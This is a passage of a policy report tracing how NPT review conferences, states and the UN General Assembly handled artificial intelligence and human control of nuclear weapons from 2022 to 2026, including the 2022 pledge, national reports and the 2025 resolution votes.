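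These papers suggest why human control was missing. The three governments that had proposed it wrote a paper that condemned Russia in its opening paragraph, and neither of these two large groups of states took up the idea at the time. The drafters could have left it out without rejecting it, because it was a minor item from an unpopular source and they had hundreds of other proposals to reconcile. The Stockholm Initiative took up the idea later, writing in a 2025 United Nations document that decisions on nuclear use "must always remain with humans".

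### Why the document failed

Paragraphs 34, 35, 99, 187.50 and 187.95 of WP.77 concern the safety and control of Ukraine's nuclear sites. Most name the Zaporizhzhia plant, which Russian forces occupied in March 2022. In paragraph 34, the conference expresses "grave concern" about military activities near the plant and about the Ukrainian authorities' loss of control. Paragraph 187.50 stresses the importance of control by Ukraine's "competent authorities". None of the five paragraphs names Russia, but they clearly refer to its actions.

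Russia had already called the wording on the plant unacceptable on 22 August, according to the Arms Control Association's *State Parties Fail to Achieve Consensus at The NPT Review Conference* (2022). Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace organisation, judges in *2022 NPT Review Conference fails to deliver* that if the president had cut the passages, Ukraine would have blocked consensus instead.

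According to the United Nations record of the closing meeting, when the president asked whether the conference was ready to adopt the draft, the Russian delegate, Belousov, said that his country had one main objection. It concerned only five paragraphs, which he described as plainly political and said Russia had asked to amend rather than delete. He also denied that Russia stood alone, saying that many delegations opposed the text and might explain why if they took the floor.

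He was partly right. Many governments were unhappy with the draft, but only Russia openly refused to let it pass. The Arms Control Association reports that the others chose not to oppose consensus. Wilton Park (2023), a British conference centre for officials and experts, found that most states had accepted the language "not because it was perfect, but to protect the NPT regime". The Arms Control Association's *10th NPT Review Conference* places some of the blame on other participants, mostly EU members, for repeatedly raising Ukraine in the plenary and all three main committees. It also calls the draft weak.

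The reference to emerging technologies was therefore lost because the document as a whole was not adopted, not because of an objection to the reference itself. The other nuclear-weapon states had also been ready to block the document over matters they cared about. Project Ploughshares reports that China would have done so over a moratorium on producing fissile material, the nuclear explosive in weapons, and that France had the references to no first use removed. All five evidently found 187.37(a) tolerable by the end. This is weak evidence that they supported the clause, since it required little of them, and it does not show how they would have responded to a clause on human control.

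### What the failed draft is still worth

The parties never adopted WP.77, so its commitments are not binding. However, the conference made a separate decision to create the working group on improving the review process proposed in paragraph 187.96. The group's chair reported in the United Nations' *Recommendations to the Preparatory Committee that would improve the effectiveness, efficiency, transparency* (2023). The conference made no such decision on the dialogue on emerging technologies.

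The failure did less damage to older commitments. Much of WP.77 reaffirms what the parties agreed in 1995, 2000 and 2010, and the European Leadership Network's *Stop the bleeding* (2024) still treats the 2010 action plan as the main standard for judging the nuclear-weapon states. Burroughs (2022), a disarmament lawyer, argues that some past commitments are so closely tied to Article VI that they "cannot be read out of existence". Neither argument applies to 187.37(a), because the 2010 plan contains no promise on emerging technologies.

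Official NPT papers mention the failed 2022 draft mainly to note that the parties did not agree on it. The 2024 chair's summary, published by the United Nations, records regret that the 2015 and 2022 conferences did not agree on a substantive final document.

Researchers have used the draft more, as evidence of what nearly won agreement, but they do not always cite it accurately. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* describes 187.37(a) as a call for dialogue on the implications of emerging technologies for "nuclear risks". This is a fair interpretation, but the words "nuclear risks" appear in the Stockholm package, not in 187.37(a). Like the sentence Williams quotes, the description makes the final draft appear more specific than it was. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Clock Ticks Down*, uses the draft only to compare the length of its 187 review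 paragraphs and 102 forward-looking ones with that of the much shorter text circulated by the president of the 2026 conference.

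## What did other states ask for between 2023 and 2026?

The 2022 draft had promised only a dialogue on emerging technologies, and that promise lapsed when the draft failed, so states without nuclear weapons had to raise the subject again in the next review cycle. The chair's summary of the 2024 session has only one sentence on artificial intelligence (AI). By the spring of 2025, fourteen governments had written a working paper on emerging technologies, and the African Group and others were calling in speeches for human control of nuclear weapons.

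### 2023: no official summary

The first preparatory session, held in Vienna in the summer of 2023, produced no official summary of what delegations said about emerging technologies or any other topic. The chair drafted one, which Reaching Critical Will dates to 10 August, but Iran, Russia and Syria kept it out of the record. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF, 2026) says they considered the draft biased against Iran and in favour of Western positions.

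The chair filed his own reflections on what the next session might discuss, and UNODA lists them as WP.38 of 15 August. Egypt cited the missing summary a year later in an argument about the treaty banning nuclear weapons. But a delegation worried about AI in 2024 had no official account of how many others had raised it in 2023.

### 2024: one sentence on artificial intelligence

None of the 44 working papers from the 2024 session in Geneva mentions emerging technologies or AI in its title, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers submitted to the 2024 NPT Preparatory Committee*. Several groups' papers on nuclear risk have titles about other causes and remedies. The New Agenda Coalition blamed the nuclear-weapon states' failure to disarm for "unprecedented levels of nuclear risk". The parties to Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone recommended such zones as a way to reduce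 risk. Eleven states, including Austria, Ireland, Mexico and Thailand, filed WP.16, whose title extends that of a larger group's 2022 paper warning about automation.

The chair, Akan Rakhmetullin of Kazakhstan, dealt with AI in paragraph 23 of his summary, PC.II/WP.44. In the published UN text, "some States parties" recall the risk-reduction recommendations of a 2016 UN working group. Some also support "further work by the nuclear-weapon States on risk reduction measures", partly to keep nuclear dangers from growing because of "emerging technology, such as artificial intelligence and offensive cybercapabilities".

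The sentence assigns the work to the nuclear-weapon states without specifying what it should include. The summary does not address human control, automation, or who or what decides on a launch. In paragraph 16, some states cite the "unknown impact of new and disruptive technologies" as one reason to rethink nuclear deterrence. Paragraph 151 lists nine subjects on which many states wanted the five nuclear-weapon states to report, including measures against accidental and unauthorised use but not software in command systems.

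In these summaries, "some" normally indicates less support than "many", but delegations disputed the chair's counting. According to the NPT Preparatory Committee's *Summary record of the 16th meeting* (2024), China complained that the draft attributed to just one state a view that many had expressed, while Austria complained that points made by a single state appeared under "some States". The chair kept both labels, so the "some" in paragraph 23 does not reliably show how many governments had spoken about AI.

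The same record is more useful as evidence of priorities. Eighteen speakers commented on the draft that morning, several paragraph by paragraph, and nobody mentioned the sentence on AI. Indonesia, speaking for the Non-Aligned group, the largest in the NPT, listed eight positions it wanted the summary to reflect. They covered long-standing matters such as disarmament, nuclear sharing, no first use, export restrictions and safeguards.

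Most of the anger was about a late revision that Brazil, Egypt, Mexico and others thought had weakened the paragraphs on disarmament. Egypt described a familiar pattern in which a chair's first draft reflects the views of the non-nuclear majority, and the nuclear-weapon states then press for changes before any open debate. Ireland and New Zealand also objected to language that distinguished responsible from irresponsible nuclear threats. A similar distinction in the 2022 pledge paper had caused offence.

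### The footnote Russia required

When the committee met again that afternoon to adopt its procedural report, Russia asked for a footnote beside the entry for the chair's summary in the list of documents. Under the English wording quoted in Kuramitsu (2024), *Meeting Works to Keep NPT Goals Alive*, the summary represents "solely the views of the chairman", does not fully reflect the delegations' positions, and "shall not be considered as a basis for future work" in the review process.

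The NPT Preparatory Committee's *Compte rendu analytique de la 17e séance* (2024), the French record of the meeting, gives Russia's reasons. The Russian delegate complained that the summary left out some of what Russia had said. He added that papers from earlier conferences had lacked consensus, yet people later presented them as the basis for further work. Austria asked him to drop the last sentence of Russia's text because parts of the summary might be useful in 2026. He refused, but accepted that anyone could still refer to individual ideas in the summary. Mexico worried that people might now read earlier chairs' papers differently, since those had no footnote. The chair, who wanted to save about 20 hours of drafting and negotiation, accepted Russia's text when nobody flatly opposed it.

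The footnote is in the committee's report and not in the summary, so anyone who reads only WP.44 will not see it. It applies to the whole summary and does not single out AI. A delegation can still quote paragraph 23 as the chair's account of the debate, but Russia could use the footnote against anyone who proposed that paragraph as starting text for the 2026 conference.

### The Stockholm Initiative's paper of April 2025

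The Stockholm Initiative for Nuclear Disarmament submitted *Navigating the potential impact of emerging technologies on nuclear disarmament, arms control* (PC.III/WP.35), a five-page working paper dated 25 April 2025, three days before that year's session opened in New York. Alvira describes it as the first document within the NPT devoted to the effects of emerging technologies. It is the only one of the session's 42 working papers with that subject in its title, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers submitted to the 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee*.

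The sponsors are Argentina, Canada, Ethiopia, Finland, Germany, Japan, Jordan, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. None has nuclear weapons, but seven belong to NATO, and Japan and South Korea also rely on American nuclear protection. This may help explain why the sponsors wrote about managing AI in nuclear forces and did not propose banning it.

The sponsors first had to explain why the subject belonged in an NPT review. In paragraph 5 they concede that managing emerging technologies is "not a direct implementation of article VI", but argue that it can support disarmament, for example by improving verification. They also recall that at the 2022 conference "a call was made" for more regular dialogue on the "potential implications of emerging technologies", which closely follows paragraph 187.37(a) of the failed final document. The vague phrase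 "a call was made" let them reuse the language without claiming that the conference had adopted it.

#### Risks and benefits under the treaty's three pillars

Diplomats usually divide the NPT into three "pillars": disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The sponsors' concerns about nuclear war come under disarmament. In paragraph 8 they warn that AI in weapons systems or decision-making could contribute to misinterpretation because of design flaws, biased data or algorithms, misuse, or the way the software interacts with a complicated conflict. Paragraph 9 covers cyberattacks, which could feed false signals into warning systems and convince leaders that an attack was imminent. Paragraph 10 covers anti-satellite weapons, which could damage the early-warning and communications systems that many states keep in space.

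In each of these cases, a person could still make the final decision but base it on false information, so the sponsors asked for both human control and protection of the systems that inform those decisions.

They also see benefits for disarmament. Remote sensors could send inspectors data in real time, AI could search satellite images for signs of a treaty violation, and simulations could explore the effects of different arms cuts. On non-proliferation, they say AI could help the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) spot anomalies in its monitoring data. They give peaceful uses only one paragraph, in which they recognise "potential benefits" and look forward to an IAEA symposium on AI and nuclear energy in December 2025.

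The sponsors do not reconcile their fears about algorithms with their hopes for them. An algorithm that can misread a satellite image and raise a false alarm can also produce a false accusation of cheating. The sponsors could reasonably answer that inspectors normally have far longer to check an anomaly than a leader has to respond to a missile warning, but they do not. They also list less need for on-site inspections as a benefit, even though such inspections are one way to catch these errors.

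#### The recommendations

The sponsors addressed their recommendations to the 2026 Review Conference. They recommended that all parties learn more about the technologies, discuss how AI could help the IAEA, explore the use of AI in verification, and support education. The more demanding recommendations, in paragraphs 21 to 24, are mainly for the nuclear-weapon states.

Paragraph 21 encourages the five to discuss, among themselves and with other states, how emerging technologies affect their command systems and decision-making. It also calls on them not to attack or interfere with other states' nuclear command, control and communications. Under paragraph 22, all parties, and the five in particular, would report regularly on what they are doing about technological risks. Paragraph 23 recommends "fail-safe reviews", independent checks of whether nuclear weapons and related systems are safe,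 secure and reliable. Paragraph 24 contains the request for human control.

The promise not to interfere with command systems is the most ambitious of these. An earlier 2022 draft probably contained a broader promise to avoid technological actions that could raise nuclear risks, and paragraph 21 would restore part of it in a more specific form. The new promise would be hard to enforce because states spy on each other's military networks, and a government that finds an intruder in its command system may be unable to tell whether the intruder wants information or is preparing an attack.

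The sponsors assume that new technologies will affect nuclear command and control systems. They want the states that own these systems to understand the effects, report on them and keep people in charge of decisions, but none of their recommendations would exclude AI from the systems.

#### How the paper carries over the 2022 pledge

In paragraph 24 the sponsors call on the five nuclear-weapon states to "commit or reaffirm their commitment" to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Only France, the United Kingdom and the United States had made this promise in an NPT paper, in 2022. "Reaffirm" applies to them, and "commit" to any of the five that had not yet made it. The sponsors welcome the 2022 pledge and a November 2024 statement on the same subject by the United States and China.

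They reproduced the pledge loosely, however, and described what people should control in several different ways.

| Passage | What people keep | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| The 2022 pledge | Control and involvement | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| WP.35, paragraph 7 | Control and involvement | Decisions that could lead to nuclear use |
| WP.35, paragraph 8 | The decisions themselves | Deployment or use |
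| WP.35, paragraph 24, the request | Control | Decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| WP.35, paragraph 24, describing the 2022 pledge | Involvement | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |

The sponsors describe the 2022 pledge as one of "human involvement", but the three governments had promised "human control and involvement". This omits control, the stronger standard. It is probably a careless paraphrase rather than a retreat, because the sponsors ask for control in the previous sentence.

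More importantly, the request is narrower than the 2022 pledge. It covers decisions to use nuclear weapons but does not mention the actions that inform them, such as assessing a warning, although the sponsors had just explained how software could corrupt that assessment. Paragraph 8 is broader in one respect, because "deployment" would include moving weapons into position, which the pledge does not clearly cover.

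### What delegations said in 2025

Spain spoke for the Stockholm Initiative in the disarmament debate on 1 May, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee*. Nigeria spoke for the African Group the same day. The table compares what six speakers said about AI and related technologies, as quoted by Alvira.

| Speaker and date | On the technology | On human control |
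|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica, 28 April | Emerging technologies, including AI and autonomous systems, need "urgent integration" into the governance of the non-proliferation regime | None |
| Indonesia, 29 April | New technologies in systems for weapons of mass destruction pose "unknown risks" | "Meaningful and effective human control" |
| Holy See, 29 April | Cyber technologies and autonomous components in command and early-warning systems create vulnerabilities and raise ethical and legal questions | None |
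| African Group, 1 May | "Deep concern" about any attempt to use AI in managing nuclear weapons | "Full and meaningful human control" over nuclear weapons and delivery systems |
| South Korea, 1 May | Emerging technologies such as AI make a commitment necessary | The wording of the 2022 pledge, for all nuclear-weapon states |
| Brazil, 2 May | The meeting should consider how AI in command and control affects the risk of nuclear conflict | None |

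South Korea made the most practical proposal. Its delegate took the 2022 pledge almost word for word but replaced "we" with the nuclear-weapon states (NWS), so that it would cover all five. South Korea recommended that the Review Conference "call on all NWS to endorse and implement" the commitment. The delegate noted that 63 states had agreed to the same call at a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024. He also cited the Stockholm Initiative's paper as a source for the call, although the paper's request is less exact than South Korea's.

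The African Group went further and asked for control over delivery systems as well as weapons, which would include missiles and aircraft. It also presented human control as a measure "pending the total elimination" of nuclear weapons, so that nobody could treat it as a reason to keep them. South Korea's passage has no such condition. The Group did not define "full and meaningful" control, and the similar phrase "meaningful human control" has been disputed for years in talks on autonomous conventional weapons. But the Group has more than 50 members, so its statement gave the general idea of human control much wider backing than the Stockholm Initiative's 14 sponsors could.

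Asking for human control is different from asking states to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. A state that promised human control could still use AI to sort warning data or compare options, provided people stayed in charge. A ban on AI in command and control would prohibit these uses even if a president made every decision personally. The case for a ban is that a leader who depends on an AI assessment may be in charge only formally. The case against it is that governments have not agreed on how to distinguish AI from ordinary software, and outsiders cannot inspect the systems.

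None of the six speakers plainly asked for a ban. The African Group came closest, since its concern extended to "any attempt" to bring AI into the management of nuclear weapons, but it demanded only human control. Brazil warned that AI in command and control could be "profoundly destabilising" and could encourage states to build more and better weapons, but it asked the meeting only to consider the matter. The Holy See described dangers without proposing a rule for AI. Costa Rica focused on bringing the technologies under the regime's governance but did not say how.

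Human control was also still new to some of these governments. In 2025 the Non-Aligned group, which includes Indonesia and most African states, filed eight working papers with the same titles as its eight from 2024. They covered subjects such as nuclear testing, safeguards and the Middle East, and none was about emerging technologies.

### Why the 2025 session made no recommendations

The third preparatory session was supposed to turn proposals like these into recommendations for the Review Conference. Its chair, Harold Agyeman of Ghana, circulated a draft package of substantive recommendations. He also sought agreement on a separate package to strengthen the review process and, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee*, had drafted a paper on its elements before the session began.

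Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the package on the review process came close to consensus, but disputes broke out on the final day among some of the nuclear-weapon states, including China. The impasse over procedure ended efforts to agree on the substantive recommendations. Nothing in this account suggests that the disputes involved AI or human control.

The procedural dispute still affected the prospects for human control. Many non-nuclear-weapon states wanted the five nuclear-weapon states to answer questions about their national reports. New Zealand proposed a trial discussion of this kind in 2024 on behalf of more than 40 states, and Ireland pressed for more transparency and accountability on behalf of 49 on the last day of the 2025 session. The Stockholm Initiative's plan relied heavily on reporting. If the five did report on AI in their command systems, other governments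 would need a chance to question them, because a state can easily write that humans remain in control without explaining how.

### Papers for the 2026 conference

The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (WP.32, 25 March 2026) has 97 numbered paragraphs and mentions neither AI nor human control. The Initiative's twelve members are Australia, Canada, Chile, Germany, Japan, Mexico, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Poland, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Their paper was one of the broadest submitted to the conference. UNODA's list of working papers ran to at least number 71 by the time the conference ended in May.

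It comes closest in item 8 of the eleven risk-reduction measures listed in paragraph 28: "Minimizing vulnerabilities related to potentially disruptive new technologies and cyber capacities". The twelve states wanted the conference to encourage further work on such measures, which is weaker than asking the nuclear-weapon states to adopt them. The Stockholm Initiative had used similar language in 2025, when it recommended a dialogue to "understand and minimize potential vulnerabilities", and the sentence that Williams attributes to the 2022 draft is also similar.

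"Vulnerabilities" is a poor substitute for human control. The word suggests weaknesses that an enemy could exploit or that could lead to an accident. A well-protected system that launched missiles automatically might have few such weaknesses and no human control at all. It would be easier to object to such a system under other items in paragraph 28, such as preventing "unintended or accidental use", but they do not require a person to make the decision to launch either.

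The omission is surprising because Canada, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands had all sponsored the Stockholm Initiative's paper eleven months earlier, and Nigeria had delivered the African Group's statement. It does not show that any of the twelve opposed human control. They said they had based their recommendations largely on the group's earlier papers. In this cycle, those papers covered subjects such as nuclear testing, transparency, education and peaceful uses, but not emerging technologies, so a text based on them was likely to leave out human control. In paragraph 27, the twelve acknowledged the Stockholm Initiative's work on risk reduction without mentioning its request for human control.

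Another group that worked on nuclear risks throughout the cycle included both states without nuclear weapons and the three governments behind the 2022 pledge. In 2024 Switzerland spoke for 19 states, including Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Thailand as well as France, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the NPT Preparatory Committee's record, Switzerland listed transparency, communication, restraint in doctrine and deployments, security assurances and arms control as ways to reduce risk. The list did not include human control, although three of the 19 states had already promised it. Seventeen of these states filed a joint paper, *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear Conflict*, in 2025. UNODA lists a paper with the same title, from "multiple States", as WP.12 of the 2026 conference.

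## What have the five nuclear-weapon states said and done since 2022?

By May 2026, all five nuclear-weapon states had publicly supported human control of nuclear weapons in some form, according to the Arms Control Association. They never did so jointly. *10 Issues to Watch in the 2026 Review Conference* (Elbahtimy, 2026) describes the five states' own forum, which dates from 2009, as paralysed and unable to agree on even minimal measures. Each government has therefore used its own wording or wording shared with one or two others. In December 2025, four of the five voted against a UN General Assembly resolution that demanded human control.

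### United States

The United States has kept much the same policy under the Biden and Trump administrations. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop". The Trump administration repeated the promise in its national report to the 2026 Review Conference, a report the Arms Control Association dates to May. The promise applies "in all cases", both to informing the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use and to carrying them out.

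The 2026 version omits the 2022 words "all actions critical to". This could broaden the promise, because officials can no longer exempt a step by calling it uncritical. It could also weaken the promise, because the 2022 version required a person for every critical action, while the 2026 version might require only one person somewhere in the process of "informing" the President. For example, an officer signing off a final warning report could meet the 2026 wording even if software had done everything before that. The omission may only be an abbreviation, since the same administration had repeated the fuller 2022 pledge at the UN seven months earlier.

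Congress has put a related principle into law. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 made it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle that carrying out a presidential decision on nuclear use requires "positive human actions". Under that principle, somebody must act for an order to go ahead, which rules out having a human only on the loop, able to stop the order but not needed to carry it out.

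The act is harder to drop than a posture review, because a new administration cannot repeal it alone. But its principle is worded as "should not", which is weaker than "must not", and it applies only to carrying out the President's decisions, not to the information used to make them. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, a campaign group that welcomed the measure, explains that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications while people keep the final authorisation.

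The United States told the 2026 conference that it had held a "voluntary side event" to discuss its national report. Many states without nuclear weapons had asked for a chance to question the five nuclear-weapon states about their reports. They can do so at a side event, but only if a nuclear-weapon state chooses to hold one.

### France and the United Kingdom

According to the Arms Control Association, France cited the 2022 pledge in its 2026 national report under the heading "Control over nuclear weapons and decision of use". The heading refers directly to the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the pledge only implies. Otherwise, France appears to have restated its existing commitment without extending it.

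Britain published its latest report, the *UK National Report for the 11th Review Conference* (2026), on 26 February 2026. It covers the whole review cycle from 2022 and follows a standard format that the five nuclear-weapon states adopted in 2013. The government also reaffirmed the commitments of the 2000 and 2010 conferences and said it hoped for consensus on stronger transparency and accountability.

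The Arms Control Association's survey of national positions draws on the American, French and Russian reports but not on the British one. For Britain it cites the 2022 joint pledge, the outcome document of the 2024 Seoul summit on military AI, and the 2022 defence AI strategy, which promises "human political control". The omission is weak evidence about what the British report contains, because the survey is a short factsheet. Britain's position is fairly clear anyway, since it joined France and the United States in repeating the pledge in October 2025.

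All three governments endorsed the Seoul document, which repeats the pledge's wording on human control and involvement almost unchanged. Pakistan, which is outside the NPT, also endorsed it. The Arms Control Association records no endorsement by China or Russia.

### Russia

In its 2026 national report, Russia wrote that it always ensures that human judgment and involvement have a "decisive role" in "the field of nuclear weapons", and that its highest military and political leaders exercise strict oversight. The Arms Control Association quotes the passage in an unofficial machine translation, so the wording may be inexact.

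Even so, Russia's formula differs from the 2022 pledge in substance as well as wording. A "decisive role" for people implies that something else may have a lesser role, and Russia did not specify which stages of a nuclear decision people must control. Russia described what it does now, while France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised what they "will" do. On the other hand, "the field of nuclear weapons" is very broad, and Russia identified the level at which oversight takes place, which the 2022 pledge did not.

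Russia had already explained why it distrusts more detailed language. In a comment on a General Assembly resolution about military AI, it called human control over AI-equipped weapons "an important constraint" and held that the human decision-maker bears responsibility for the use of force. But it opposed putting several popular terms into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. They included "meaningful human control", "forms and degree of human involvement", and "context-appropriate human control and judgement", as well as requirements that AI be predictable or explainable. The Arms Control Association dates the comment to December 2024, but the Assembly did not adopt the resolution until 24 December, so Russia may have sent the comment in 2025.

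The comment concerned military AI in general, and the argument comes mostly from the long-running talks on autonomous conventional weapons. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the chair of those talks introduced "context-appropriate human control and judgment" as a compromise, and that most states accepted it in 2025. India and Israel had reservations. The United States argued that control and judgment are useful guidance but not existing legal requirements. Russia is therefore not alone in thinking that the terms lack a settled legal meaning.

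The objection has some force, because two governments can both promise "meaningful" control and mean quite different things. But states usually settle such definitions by negotiating, and Russia has shown little interest in negotiations that might lead to limits. *Tech Won't Save Us* (Acheson, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Russia saw no convincing argument for limiting any weapon system that uses AI, so a better definition would probably not have changed its position.

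Russia also left "decisive role" undefined in its own national report. This is awkward but not quite inconsistent, because a government decides what the words mean when it describes its own practice, but other states can dispute its interpretation once it accepts the same words in an agreement.

### China

China made its clearest statement on 16 November 2024, when President Xi Jinping and US President Joe Biden "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also discussed the need to consider carefully the risks of military AI.

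The two leaders addressed the decision itself but not the warning and assessment before it or the transmission of orders after it. "Affirmed the need" is also looser wording than "we will maintain".

A year later the Chinese government published a white paper on arms control. In a sentence that the Arms Control Association quotes, the paper said it was essential that people bear "the ultimate responsibility" and control "all relevant weapons systems", to prevent any unauthorised action. This covers the systems themselves as well as the decision to use them. But the sentence does not mention nuclear weapons, and China can decide which systems are "relevant".

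"Ultimate responsibility" is a weak standard on its own, because a commander can be responsible for something a machine did without human approval. The stated purpose is to prevent unauthorised actions, which is closer to keeping weapons in safe custody than to making sure a leader understands a warning. Neither Chinese statement is an NPT document, and the Arms Control Association cites no NPT paper in which China has made the promise.

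### Interest in AI for nuclear operations

While making these statements, all five governments have been considering AI for functions in their nuclear forces that "might directly or indirectly affect nuclear decision-making", according to the European Leadership Network (2025). They have ageing equipment to replace, they want the benefits of AI, and they fear falling behind their rivals.

*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, reproduces a comparison by the European Leadership Network's Alice Saltini of how American, Chinese and Russian sources discuss AI in nuclear command and control. All three sets of sources show interest in using AI for early warning, command and control, and targeting. American sources express interest in better assessment of attacks and more advanced decision support. Chinese sources list command and decision-making among the main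 areas for AI in national defence, though some Chinese strategists worry about trusting it too much. Russian sources mention rapid threat detection, damage prediction, and help with planning retaliation.

The comparison covers what people in these countries write about, so it shows where their interest lies but doesn't prove what their armed forces have installed. Hardly anyone proposes that a machine should decide on nuclear war. The uses under discussion mostly affect what a leader knows and which options the leader sees before deciding. The 2022 pledge and the American national report cover that stage, at least in principle, but the Biden–Xi statement does not.

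### The General Assembly resolution

Mexico drafted a resolution on AI in nuclear command and control in 2025 and began consulting other governments in July. The draft, known to diplomats as L.56, became UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025).

In paragraph 1, the Assembly "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. In paragraph 2, it urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies that affirm this principle and put it into practice. The policies should also state that AI-equipped systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Paragraph 3 calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures in UN disarmament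 bodies and in meetings of treaty parties, which would include those of the NPT. Paragraph 4 puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the following year. The resolution is not legally binding, despite the word "demands".

The preamble takes note of the Biden–Xi statement and of the 2022 pledge. It attributes the pledge only to France and the United Kingdom, although the United States co-sponsored it, and omits the pledge's final words about nuclear employment. It cites no Russian statement.

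The First Committee, where the Assembly deals with disarmament, approved the draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. No country with nuclear weapons voted in favour. Four nuclear-weapon states, the United States, Russia, France and the United Kingdom, voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). So did North Korea and Israel, which also have nuclear weapons, and Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research institute.

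Delegations also voted separately on two paragraphs. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) identifies these as the sixth paragraph of the preamble, on the technical weaknesses of AI, and paragraph 4, on the future agenda. The Assembly kept both, by 104 to 7 and 104 to 8 respectively. It did not vote separately on paragraph 1, which contains the demand for human control, so no state has a recorded vote on that demand alone.

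### How the five explained their votes

France spoke for itself, the United Kingdom and the United States in *Explanation of vote After the vote* (2025). The three governments gave one reason for not supporting the draft: it did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They then repeated their "long-standing commitment" to human control and involvement in almost the same words as in 2022.

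Russia explained its position more fully the day before the vote, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate argued that states should not separate AI in nuclear forces from the wider question of strategic stability, and that the countries with nuclear weapons should lead any discussion of such a sensitive subject. He called the draft premature because governments had no shared definition of AI or of human control, which he said would make any commitment speculative and open to different interpretations. He urged other delegations to vote against the draft too.

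China's reasons are less clear. Reaching Critical Will lists it among the states that explained their votes on the draft, but at the 30 October meeting its delegate discussed only a Japanese resolution on disarmament. He said openness about nuclear forces should be voluntary and depend on each country's conditions. If China took the same view of Mexico's draft, it would not have welcomed the request to publish nuclear policies, even though the preamble cited Xi's statement with approval.

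| State | Latest statement on human control | Vote on 1 December 2025 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" in all cases (national report, 2026) | Against | Too little on the benefits of AI |
| France | Cites the 2022 pledge (national report, 2026) | Against | Too little on the benefits of AI |
| United Kingdom | Repeats the 2022 pledge (joint explanation, October 2025) | Against | Too little on the benefits of AI |
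| Russia | People play a "decisive role" (national report, 2026) | Against | Premature, undefined terms, wrong setting |
| China | "Relevant" weapons systems under human control (white paper, November 2025) | Abstained | None given at the 30 October meeting |

The United States also had an objection that its two allies did not share. Acheson reports that in the October debate it rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance over AI". It opposed a broader resolution on military AI in 2025 on the same grounds, although it had supported an earlier version in 2024. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, connects the change to President Trump's aim of American dominance in the technology. France and the United Kingdom co-sponsored the broader resolution, according to the United Nations voting record. They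 were evidently willing to discuss military AI at the UN, but would not support this text on nuclear command.

### Do the votes contradict the promises?

Rejecting Mexico's General Assembly resolution does not literally contradict the 2022 pledge by France, the United Kingdom and the United States. A government can support human control and still reject a particular text about it, and the resolution asked for more than the pledge. The three states had promised human control of "critical" actions, while the resolution called for human control and oversight of entire command and communications systems. A network that automatically reroutes messages around a damaged link could be compatible with the pledge, if the government did not count rerouting as a critical action, but would be harder to reconcile with the resolution. The pledge also does not commit the three states to publish their policies,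 explain how they work in practice, or develop common standards with other states.

A state's vote on the December 2025 resolution is a poor guide to whether it favours human control. Argentina opposed the resolution, although that April it had co-sponsored the Stockholm Initiative's paper, which asked all five nuclear-weapon states to commit to human control. Switzerland and Japan also sponsored that paper, but Switzerland voted for the resolution and Japan abstained, as both explained in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

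But France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text neglected AI's benefits, not that the demand was too broad, and this objection does not adequately explain a vote against the text. The preamble does mention benefits, though only for disarmament and risk reduction. Australia wanted more about the opportunities, and Switzerland thought the text could have included more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, but both voted in favour. Japan wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities and abstained. The three governments could also have voted in favour or abstained and still put their reservation on record.

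They could also have asked for a separate vote on paragraph 1 and supported it, since France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States requested the votes on the draft. Supporting the paragraph would have shown that they opposed only the rest of the text. If they thought it too broad, they could have said so. Switzerland made a similar criticism, that the text ignored the particular problems of ensuring human control in the nuclear field.

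ORF argues that the nuclear-armed opponents wanted to avoid future commitments that could limit their strategic options. This fits the text better than the official explanation does, because paragraphs 2 to 4 would have other governments ask how human control works in practice, in several forums and again the next year. But the argument is an inference, and it does not explain why China, India and Pakistan, which have similar reasons to avoid limits, only abstained. Egypt's delegate was blunter about the outcome, regretting that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition to seek agreement and that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back".

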